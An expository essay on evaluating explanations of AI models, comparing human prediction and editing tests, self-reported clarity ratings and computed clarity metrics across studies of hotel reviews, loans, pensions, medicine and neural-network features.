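Predicting a model's output may be too demanding a test, because people can learn something about a model without knowing how all its parts combine. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore added an editing task to a study of models that detect fake hotel reviews. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, at about 60% accuracy, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. The models were 88% to 90% accurate.

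The 173 participants first guessed whether the model had labelled a review genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its answer, without altering what the review said about the hotel. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but couldn't add a made-up complaint about rude staff. The model's output updated as they typed. During training, most groups, but not the control groups, also saw highlights on words that had influenced the model. Nobody saw highlights during the test.

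None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses about the model's output, but some improved their editing. The most successful group worked with BERT, a neural network for processing text. They saw highlights and lists of 20 words typical of each label, which the researchers obtained by training a simpler model to imitate BERT. In the test, this group changed BERT's answer for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% in the control group, but they guessed its output correctly 56% of the time, about the same as the control group's 57%.

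The editing task evidently measured some knowledge that the prediction task did not, although that knowledge may have been shallow. Around a fifth of this group's edits used words from the lists, and people can swap in listed words without understanding why they work. Participants also saw the effect of every edit and could succeed by trial and error, so the comparison with a control group matters here too.

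Removing the explanations before testing people changed the results considerably. For a simple word-based model, participants who could see highlights changed the model's answer for 37% of reviews during training, compared with 8% in the control group. In the test, without highlights, the figures were 16% and 15%. The highlights helped people find the right words in one review, but people learned little that they could apply to the next. Whether this counts against the explanation depends on its purpose. A bank officer will have the explanation at hand for every decision, while an applicant may receive one letter and have to remember it months later.

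### What the tests miss

A person can predict well without understanding the model. Suppose a participant notices only that the model rejects applicants with low incomes. If income decides nine out of ten test cases, and the tenth applicant is rejected for high debt despite a good income, the participant will score 90% without having learned that debt matters. Researchers can add more cases that debt decides, but some people who predict those correctly will still misstate the rule when asked to describe it.

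People can also understand an explanation and then forget it, as participants in Hase and Bansal's study reported. Colin and colleagues reduced this problem by letting people look back at the training images, and Arora and colleagues did so by asking one test question after every two training examples. The explanations still didn't improve predictions about hotel reviews, so forgetting probably wasn't the only obstacle there.

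Prior knowledge is harder to deal with. Tests about aliens or obscure leaves stop people from answering by common sense, but real readers bring beliefs to an explanation. A borrower convinced that fifteen years in one job should guarantee a loan may misread the bank's rules because of that belief, and a test about aliens would not reveal this mistake.

The tests also take more effort than ratings. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000, and each participant worked for 90 minutes. Colin and colleagues kept the cost to about $50 per method and scenario by using online workers for five to eight minutes each. Tests with doctors or loan officers would cost far more, which is one reason language models are appealing as simulated readers.

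Most participants in these studies were online workers, many in the United States, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Results can also depend on how the researcher describes the input. *Features of Explainability* (2022), an experiment with 127 volunteers, found that people's predictions were more accurate with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but not more accurate than with causal explanations. People understood both kinds more readily when the explanations referred to categories rather than quantities. A test that describes incomes only as "low" or "high" could therefore overestimate how well borrowers would understand the same explanation in euros.

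## Do explanations that people call clear help them understand the model?

Clarity ratings take much less effort to collect than prediction tests, but whether they can replace those tests depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose a bank has a short letter and a long letter explaining the same rejection. On average, readers rate the short letter 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and the long one 3.5. If readers of the short letter also predict the model's decisions better, the bank could have picked the better letter from the ratings alone. But the bank might want to know which customers have understood their letter. It can use ratings for that only if, among people who read the same letter, those who rate it 5 predict better than those who rate it 2.

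Clarity ratings can be linked to understanding across letters without being linked among readers of the same letter, and vice versa. Everyone who reads the short letter might predict better than everyone who reads the long one, even if ratings within each group differ only because some readers rate more generously.

### Do higher-rated explanations help more?

Hase and Bansal also had participants rate the explanations in their prediction tests. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. The models predicted whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, participants saw one type of explanation and answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings and how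 much the explanations changed participants' prediction accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Film reviews: rating | Film reviews: change in accuracy | Income: rating | Income: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (feature attributions) | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that makes the output very likely) | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar example) | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
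| Decision boundary (edits that change the output) | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite (all four combined) | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

For income, LIME had the highest rating and the only statistically significant gain in accuracy. It also had the highest rating for film reviews, where it improved accuracy by only one point. The composite had the second-highest rating in both cases but hardly improved predictions about income. The margin of error on each change is roughly 9 to 13 points, so these results can't show whether higher-rated methods improve accuracy more.

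A more controlled approach is to make some explanations worse on purpose. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varying only faithfulness. They had 200 people predict whether a simulated AI would put wavy lines in class A or class B. One feature decided each line's class, a peak for A or a valley for B, but the researchers hid it among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of each line. In the fully faithful version, the highlight marked the deciding feature. In the others, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that feature.

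The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley, so it didn't reveal the answer. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Faithfulness of the heatmap | Average prediction accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
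| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with a loss of 15 points or a gain of nearly two points. Reducing faithfulness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people's accuracy was already close to what guessing would give.

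Ratings fell much less. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% faithfulness and 37% at 55% faithfulness. Those two groups had 98 people, about 38 of whom agreed, of whom only six could name the right pattern. At least 30 people therefore felt that they understood the AI but couldn't say what distinguished the two classes. Abstract patterns are hard to describe in words, but nobody in these groups predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly either.

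A researcher who used the average ratings to choose between the fully faithful heatmap and the 55% version would have chosen correctly, but would have greatly overestimated how many people the worse version had helped. The worse version might even have done harm by drawing attention to the wrong part of the line, but the study can't show this because every group saw a heatmap.

Ratings were less useful for detecting explanations with no real content. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants worked through ten practice cases and saw the best age after each one. A third also received useful explanations, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third received "placebic" explanations,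 which look like explanations but add nothing, for instance that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest received no explanation. All participants then completed ten test cases without help.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |

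In the test, people who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly better than those who had seen none (p = 0.073). Participants also received a bonus that shrank with each year of error and disappeared at four years. Measured by this bonus, people who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than both those who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.0075) and those who had seen none (p = 0.036). The evidence that useful explanations taught people more than practice alone is suggestive, but it depends on how errors are scored.

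Participants were equally satisfied with the useful and placebic (empty) explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. However, the satisfaction score included items such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", which have little to do with clarity. A separate score for explanatory power came closer to measuring clarity, with items such as whether the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better". Useful explanations scored somewhat higher on it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but the researchers couldn't show that the scores were equivalent either, so the study leaves open whether people find empty explanations as clear as useful ones.

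It also taught people about a subject rather than a trained model. The right answers came from a pension calculator, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Similarly, a borrower who learns that lenders dislike high debt gains knowledge of lending that may not match how the bank's model works.

Which explanation people prefer can also depend on the task they are doing when they state a preference. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. Its explanations either listed the ingredients it had recognised or showed four similar meals.

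In one experiment, 183 people predicted an AI's judgement of meals with the help of explanations that showed either similar meals or lists of ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but 62% preferred the similar meals. In another experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. Of those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the AI more when it used them. Yet when the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference.

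A design team that followed these preferences would have chosen the explanation that left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. But people can prefer an explanation without finding it clearer. Participants also rated how well they understood how the AI had made each recommendation, and these ratings didn't differ significantly between the two types of explanation, so the team couldn't have used them to identify the better one.

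Evidence from medicine is mixed. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often make clinicians feel that they understand a model but rarely make their diagnoses more accurate. In one of the stronger studies they reviewed, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons assess 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. When the neurosurgeons changed a decision in response to a heatmap, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

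In another study in the review, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer assessments. The extra detail lowered both the clinicians' ratings of understandability and their diagnostic accuracy, so the lower ratings were a useful warning of worse performance. Neither study directly shows whether clinicians understood the model, because a doctor can make a correct diagnosis while ignoring the explanation.

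Some researchers use "understanding" to mean only how well people say they understand a model. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* defines a clinician's "model understanding" as self-reported understanding, and finds that feature attributions increased it more than counterfactuals or rules did. A reader who missed the definition could mistake this for evidence that attributions made clinicians better at predicting what the model would do.

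### Do people who give high ratings understand more?

Hase and Bansal also examined how individual ratings related to answers in the counterfactual simulation tests, where participants both rated explanations and made predictions. If ratings were a good guide to understanding, people should have predicted correctly more often after explanations they rated highly.

For film reviews, the researchers had 640 pairs of ratings and predictions. They estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For income, with 515 pairs, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which contain the values reasonably compatible with the data.

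Both ranges include zero, so ratings may have had no connection with accuracy. But the ranges also include a five-point gain in accuracy for each step on the scale. If the gain were the same at every step, accuracy would be about 30 points higher among people who rated an explanation 7 than among those who rated it 1, which would make ratings very useful. The study was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association.

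Some people rate more generously than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis with each person's ratings measured against their own average. For film reviews, a rating one standard deviation above a person's average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points, which makes a real link even harder to rule out.

Two features of the test would have made a link hard to detect. Each prediction was scored only as right or wrong, and a person who understood nothing still had a 50% chance of being right. Most of the explanations also barely improved accuracy, so even people who could judge perfectly how much an explanation had helped them would have had little benefit to report.

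Baer and colleagues had a better measure of each person's performance because everyone made 20 test predictions. Participants rated the explanations on five items, including how well they understood the AI and how complete the explanations seemed. No item's correlation with prediction accuracy, averaged across the four groups, exceeded 0.24. The items correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, which is what a halo effect would produce.

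The correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully faithful heatmaps, but were mostly close to zero in the other groups. The researchers suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are faithful.

Luck can explain part of this pattern. People who guess on 20 two-way questions score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In the groups with 70% and 55% faithfulness, the standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points. Chance alone would therefore produce roughly three-quarters of the variance in those groups' scores, and no rating can predict who will guess well.

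In the group with 85% faithfulness, chance accounts for only about a third of the variance, yet most of the correlations were still near zero. This supports the researchers' suggestion only weakly, because with about 50 people in each group, the difference between a correlation of 0.35 in one group and zero in another falls just short of statistical significance.

In the group with fully faithful heatmaps, the correlations between ratings and accuracy were 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28. Ratings may therefore be least informative about the people who most need help, although these groups are too small to establish this.

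Answers from the same 23 people also show that a prediction score is an imperfect measure of understanding. Twelve named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned to respond to the shape under the heatmap without being able to describe it. The weak link between ratings and accuracy may therefore not be due to the ratings alone. Among people who could name the pattern, 12 of 14 predicted well when the heatmap was fully faithful, but only 8 of 17 did at 85% faithfulness.

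Shymanski and colleagues found a clearer link. People who rated the explanations higher for explanatory power made smaller errors in the pension test (correlation −0.32). Satisfaction with the practice session also correlated with smaller errors (−0.39), but satisfaction with the AI agent had almost no correlation with error (−0.07).

However, participants saw their error and bonus after every answer in the test, and only then rated the explanations. Someone who had just earned a good bonus might credit the explanations for it. The correlation could therefore mean that people knew their scores, not that they could sense how much they had understood. The participants who predicted the classes of wavy lines got no such feedback during the test.

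A review by Ud Din and colleagues cites *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that clinicians overestimate their understanding of AI outputs for eye scans. Its 27 interviewees were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists, but the review calls them all ophthalmologists. The review also describes the study inconsistently, once as comparing clinicians' self-assessments with their actual comprehension and once as recording only self-assessments. The study's abstract mentions rating scales for understanding and trust, but its main results are about trust. Experienced clinicians correctly lost trust when the AI was wrong about a complex case, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. The claim that clinicians overestimate their understanding should carry little weight unless the full results support it.

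### Easy explanations that mislead

The finding by Xuan and colleagues that people over-interpret even easy explanations comes from a study of 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers used four types of explanation:

- a chart of how important each feature was to the model as a whole
- a map of how the output changed with two of the features
- a counterfactual
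- the structure of the model itself.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and another about information it left out. In the loan example, a chart might show that income is the most important feature overall. An applicant with a high income could wrongly conclude that the model counted their income against them. The chart doesn't show whether income helped or harmed any particular applicant, so the right response is that you can't tell from the chart.

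Participants' ratings were a good guide to how well they understood the information in the explanations. They rated the map and the chart easiest to understand, and correctly answered 85% and 68% of the questions about their contents. They rated the counterfactual and the model structure harder, and scored 53% and 50%. This is some of the best evidence that ratings can reflect a form of understanding.

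The ratings didn't reflect the mistakes people made about missing information. Even with counterfactuals, where participants did best, only 39% recognised that the explanation didn't answer the question. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading, but their main analysis only partly supports this. People misread counterfactuals significantly less often than the other types, but they didn't misread the model structure significantly less often than the easy chart or map. If difficulty protected people from false conclusions, the model structure should have done so too.

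Confidence could also be misleading. When the explanation contained the information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. When it didn't, people who thought they had found an answer tended to be more confident than those who realised there wasn't one. The second difference was significant for the chart and the model structure. Counting only confident answers would therefore exclude some of the most careful readers.

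### Why people overestimate their understanding

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand something much more deeply than they do. A person who uses a zip every day may feel that they know how it works until someone asks them to explain it.

Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI. According to Xuan and colleagues, people in the study who saw feature attributions for individual cases drew conclusions about the whole model. Shymanski and colleagues add that participants rated their own understanding lower after a test. In the loan example, an applicant who sees −0.7 for income, +0.3 for employment and 0 for debt may feel that they know how the bank decides. If someone then asks them what would happen to an applicant with high debt, they may realise they don't know. The debt score was 0 because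 this applicant owed little, not because the model ignores debt.

This suggests that researchers would get more realistic ratings by asking people to rate an explanation after they have tried to use it. But people should give the ratings before they learn their scores, or they may just report how well they did.

Other research on working with algorithms has found that people judge their own performance badly. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance tended to do worse, and one by Lai and Tan in which people couldn't estimate their performance accurately. Xuan and colleagues found that people who answered more questions correctly overall were about as confident as everyone else. One likely reason is that readers judge their comprehension by whether the words make sense, which is much easier to check than whether they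 could apply the explanation to a new case.

People may also accept something as an explanation because it has the form of one. In an experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people accepted an empty excuse for a small inconvenience, and proposed that people consider the content carefully only when something prompts them to. A bank that writes "We rejected your application because it did not meet our criteria" uses the word "because" without giving a reason. But in the pension study, people who received empty ("placebic") explanations were not significantly more satisfied with their practice session than people who received none (p = 0.61), although the researchers had expected them to be.

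Buçinca and colleagues suggest that mental effort accounts for the difference. People predicting the AI's judgement had to study the explanations, so they preferred the similar meals, which they rated as less demanding. People making their own judgements about the meals could accept the AI's advice without studying its reasons, and may have taken the more demanding ingredient lists as a sign that the AI was competent.

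A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people judged meals with the AI's advice while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. This matches the result of the prediction experiment but differs from that of the experiment that used the same task as the follow-up. Talking about the explanations may have made people pay closer attention to them. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and didn't measure attention directly.

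Readers who judge their own understanding perfectly could still give a high clarity rating to an unfaithful explanation, such as the bank's letter that wrongly gave short employment as the reason for the decision, because they can see the letter but not the model. Rewording the clarity question cannot solve this problem.

### The case for ratings

Ratings still record how users experience reading an explanation, which matters to them. An applicant who finds a letter too hard to follow may stop reading, even if it is accurate. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations. They recommend using such measures alongside performance tests.

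Explanations can also help people do things other than predict a model's decisions. Most rejected borrowers want to know why the bank rejected them, and perhaps what they could change. They don't need to predict what the bank's model will decide about strangers. A borrower who says that the bank's letter answered those questions has told the bank something that a prediction test might miss. But the bank could also test the borrower's understanding directly, by asking them to name the reason for the rejection or a change that would lead to approval.

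The usefulness of ratings may also depend on who gives them. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Lopes and colleagues wrote in a review that satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from people who know the subject and the system. A loan officer is more likely than an applicant to notice that a letter omits the applicant's debts. Experts' ratings would therefore be a better check on the letter's content, but not on whether an applicant could follow it.

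Low ratings may be more trustworthy than high ones. People who say they are lost have little reason to be wrong about it, whereas more than a third of the people with the least faithful heatmaps said they understood an AI whose answers they could barely predict. A bank could reasonably use low ratings to find letters that need rewriting, but it shouldn't discard a type of explanation for low ratings alone. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people rated counterfactuals as hard to understand and short on detail, but were less likely to misread counterfactuals than any of the other explanations.

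## Can clarity be computed from the explanation itself?

A computed metric is a score calculated from the explanation, the model or the data without asking a person. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups, while earlier reviews listed between 10 and 90 individual metrics. The metrics most closely related to clarity measure things that might help a reader, such as few rules, short sentences or similar explanations for similar people. Most of the calculations are simple, but showing that readers find high-scoring explanations clearer is much harder.

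### Overlap and cover in a set of rules

Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, explain a complicated model by finding a small set of if-then rules that imitates it. A program chooses the rules, so the researchers had to express every quality they wanted as a number. One of these qualities is unambiguity, which they describe much as Markus and colleagues describe clarity: each prediction should have a single rationale. They measure it in two ways:

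overlap = the number of cases that satisfy both rule *i* and rule *j*, added up over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

cover = the number of cases that satisfy at least one rule

To keep the rules readable, they also limit or minimise the number of rules (size) and the number of conditions in them, among other things. They measure fidelity by disagreement, which is the number of cases that satisfy a rule but for which the model's output differs from the rule's, summed over all the rules.

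Suppose the bank applies its three loan rules to ten applicants:

- Low income means reject: applicants 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- High debt means reject: applicants 4 and 5.
- Long employment means approve: applicants 3, 6, 7 and 8.

Applicants 3 and 4 each fall under two rules. The formula counts every pair of rules in both orders (income with debt and debt with income), so each applicant adds 2 to the overlap, which totals 4. Cover is 8 because no rule applies to applicants 9 and 10.

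Applicant 4 has a low income and high debt, and both rules lead to rejection. Applicant 3 has a low income and long employment, so one rule leads to rejection and the other to approval. The metric penalises both cases equally because it doesn't depend on the rules' outputs. This is consistent with a definition that requires a single reason, since applicant 4 has two. But only applicant 4 can work out the decision from the rules. A bank that wanted to find confusing cases would do better to count only overlaps between rules with different outputs. The total would then be 2, all of it from applicant 3.

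The bank could also remove the overlap by adding exceptions:

- Low income means reject.
- High debt, without low income, means reject.
- Long employment, without low income or high debt, means approve.

The table compares this version with the original and with a single rule that rejects everyone, again assuming that rejection takes precedence in the software.

| Rule set | Overlap | Cover | Rules | Conditions | Disagreement |
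|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| With exceptions | 0 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| "Reject everyone" | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | At least 3 |

The exceptions remove the overlap but double the number of conditions, and a reader now has to check the income three times. Whether the new version is clearer depends on the weight given to each metric, which Lakkaraju and Caruana leave to the user or to automatic tuning. "Reject everyone" has the best possible overlap and cover with only one rule. Only the disagreement score shows that it is a poor explanation, because the model approves applicants 6, 7 and 8.

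In a user study, Lakkaraju and Caruana found that people could use the rules their method produced to reason quickly and accurately about a model. This supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that lower overlap in particular helped them.

Adding a fidelity score doesn't make these metrics safe to rely on. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that explicitly used race and gender. They then generated a rule set to explain it, using fidelity and the same measures of overlap, cover and size. But they banned race and gender from the rules and rewarded features people expect to see, such as prior jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model itself.

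The trick works because features are correlated. If nearly every low-income applicant lived in one district, a rule about the district would reproduce most of the bank's decisions without mentioning income. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's output in every case and still be misleading in this way. Their experiment measured trust, not clarity, but it shows that a program can produce an explanation that satisfies a set of metrics and still gives the wrong reasons.

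### Similar cases, short lists and short words

To check whether similar inputs get similar feature attributions, researchers often change the input slightly many times and see how far the scores move:

sensitivity = the average of |*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*)| over slightly changed inputs *x*′

Here *e*(*x*) is the list of attribution scores for input *x*, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The rejected applicant has scores of −0.7 for income, +0.3 for employment and 0 for debt. If another applicant who earns ten euros more gets −0.6, +0.4 and 0, the difference is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the second applicant instead gets −0.1, +0.3 and −0.6, the difference is 1.2, and the two could reasonably be puzzled if they compared their letters. The metric's weakness is that an explanation method can get a perfect score of 0 by giving everyone the same list.

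Other metrics reward attributions that concentrate on a few features. The simplest is sparsity, which in one version is the number of features with a score other than 0. The applicant's list has two. This count treats a score of 0.01 like a score of 0.7, so researchers also use entropy, which takes size into account:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

*pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. The applicant's shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0.61. The entropy would be 0 if income's share were 1, and 1.10 if all three features had equal shares. A low value means the explanation attributes the decision mostly to a few features, but it may not be accurate. If income, debt and employment mattered equally, the faithful explanation would have the worst possible score.

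For explanations in words, the usual tools are readability formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

"We rejected your application because your income is low" has nine words and 16 syllables, which puts it at grade 8.9. "Your SHAP value for debt is low" has seven words and eight syllables, which puts it at grade 0.6, suitable for a six-year-old. Most applicants would understand the first sentence but not the second. The formula depends only on the length of words and sentences, so reversing the word order of the first sentence would not change its grade. It can identify a letter full of long sentences, but a low grade is no evidence that a reader could follow the letter.

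### Scores named "clarity"

Two metrics are called clarity, and both concern the inner parts of neural networks. A network contains many small units, called neurons, that respond more or less strongly to each input. Researchers try to work out what each neuron responds to by looking at examples or by having a language model write a description.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, score the examples. For each neuron in an image model, their method does the following:

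1. It finds the images that activate the neuron most strongly and crops them to the relevant part.
2. A second, general-purpose model converts each crop into a vector, a long list of numbers. Crops with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. It compares every pair of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

clarity = the average cosine similarity over all pairs of crops

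If a neuron had three crops with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its clarity would be 0.8. Dreyer and colleagues describe one neuron that responded to both feathers and sunsets. In a differently trained version of the network, the closest matching neuron responded only to flamingo feathers, so its images were more uniform. Clarity is low when the crops contain distracting backgrounds or when their theme is abstract. A neuron that responded to anything striped could score badly because its crops showed zebras, shirts and road crossings, even if a person saw the stripes at once.

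Dreyer and colleagues checked their metrics against human judgements, which many designers of metrics don't do. They recruited over 218 online workers for separate studies of clarity and two related measures. In the clarity study, participants rated how easy it was to understand the common theme of a group of crops, from "very unclear" to "very clear", and chose the clearer of two groups. Computed scores correlated strongly with human judgements across the measures, with correlations above 0.74.

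The way the researchers selected participants probably helped the metric match human judgments. Each control question compared a group of crops from a single neuron with a random mixture, and the right answer was that the single neuron's group was clearer. Workers who got no more than 66% of these questions right received no pay, and the researchers discarded results below 70%, which left 74 of 90. This is a sensible way to exclude people who click at random, but it also encourages participants to treat "clear" as "all the pictures look alike", which is what the metric measures.

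Dreyer and colleagues also suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people. In a test of the related similarity measure, participants had to spot which of three groups of images came from a different neuron. They were right 85.6% of the time, while the computed scores were right over 97% of the time. However, that task has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas clarity depends on what people can see, so a theme that only a computer can detect is not clear to them.

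Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score descriptions instead. They study features inside language models, which may be single neurons or patterns that another program has extracted from many neurons. A language model reads the description of a feature and writes texts that should activate it. The researchers then compare the feature's response to these texts with its response to random ones:

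clarity = |2*P* − 1|

Each written text is paired with each random text, and *P* is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly. With five written and four random texts, there are 20 pairs. If that happens in 18 of them, *P* is 0.9 and clarity is 0.8. If the description is unrelated to the feature, *P* will be about one half and clarity will be close to 0. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a description also scores highly if its texts reliably activate the feature less than random ones do.

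In one of FADE's examples, a feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its description is "belt". Texts about belts don't activate the feature, so clarity is low, even though any reader would understand the word. The description is too broad, and penalizing that makes FADE's clarity closer to accuracy than to ease of reading. A description in technical language, meanwhile, would score well if the language model could follow it. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of ordinary prose, uses the same metric.

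To choose a model for their other ratings, Puri and colleagues compared several with GPT-4o, a larger language model. GPT-4o mini, which they used for most experiments, gave the same rating as GPT-4o in 93% of cases where GPT-4o rated a text as not expressing the concept, but in only 45% of cases where it rated the text as a partial match. These figures measure agreement between the two models, and people could still disagree with both.

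The two kinds of clarity can disagree. If a neuron responds only to flamingo feathers but is described as "sports cars", its examples would score highly for clarity under Dreyer and colleagues' formula, but its description would fail a test like FADE's. A neuron that responds to feathers and sunsets, and is described as "feathers or sunsets", would get the opposite results. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a feature to cover unrelated topics as long as the description mentions them all.

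### Seven metrics for counterfactual explanations

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether computed metrics match people's opinions. They generated counterfactual explanations for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person had, and whether a patient had heart disease. Then they calculated seven common metrics for each explanation. In the table, *x* is the original case and *x*′ is the changed one.

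| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features that differ between *x* and *x*′ |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes, Σ\|*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*\| |
| Closeness | The average distance from *x*′ to the five nearest cases in the training data |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another, averaged over all pairs |
| Oracle score | The probability that the model gives the new output, multiplied by the probability that a second model gives it |
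| Trust score | The distance from *x*′ to the nearest other class, divided by its distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | The share of the five most important features' attribution scores that belongs to changed features |

Some of these metrics conflict because of how they are defined. If the bank's counterfactual changes only the applicant's income, its sparsity is 1 and its completeness is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. If it also changes employment, completeness rises to 1 but sparsity worsens to 2, and only readers can determine which version is better.

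Liedeker and colleagues chose 85 explanations, 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease. To cover a wide range of metric scores, they grouped candidate explanations by score and sampled from every group. Each of 167 participants rated 12 explanations on five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Every explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The answers to the five questions were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.88), so they were averaged into one quality score.

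Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (*r* = 0.307, *p* = 0.004), accounting for about 9% of the variation in quality. The correlations for the other six metrics were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

The pattern differed between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had negative correlations with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations, between 0.37 and 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Diversity went with lower ratings for mushrooms but higher ratings for obesity, and with 30 explanations in each dataset, chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. A bank that validated a metric on mortgage letters could not assume it would work for credit cards.

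The direction of the preferences is less certain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the numbers before the analysis. Their conclusion that people wanted fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations follows only if they did. If they didn't, people preferred more changes, and a high trust score went with worse ratings. Either way, the correlations are the same size and differ in direction between datasets.

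### What 30 explanations can show

The study collected 2,004 sets of ratings, but each explanation counts once in the correlations, so each dataset has only 25 or 30 data points. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that this gives them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more. If the true correlation were 0.3, the chance would be about one in three. With 25 explanations, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so the lack of significant results for heart disease is weak evidence that no correlation exists.

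Small samples also exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. With 30 explanations, a measured correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be significant, even if the true correlation is smaller. Seven metrics and six ratings (the five questions and their average) gave 42 correlations per dataset, about two of which would be significant by chance if no metric were related to any rating.

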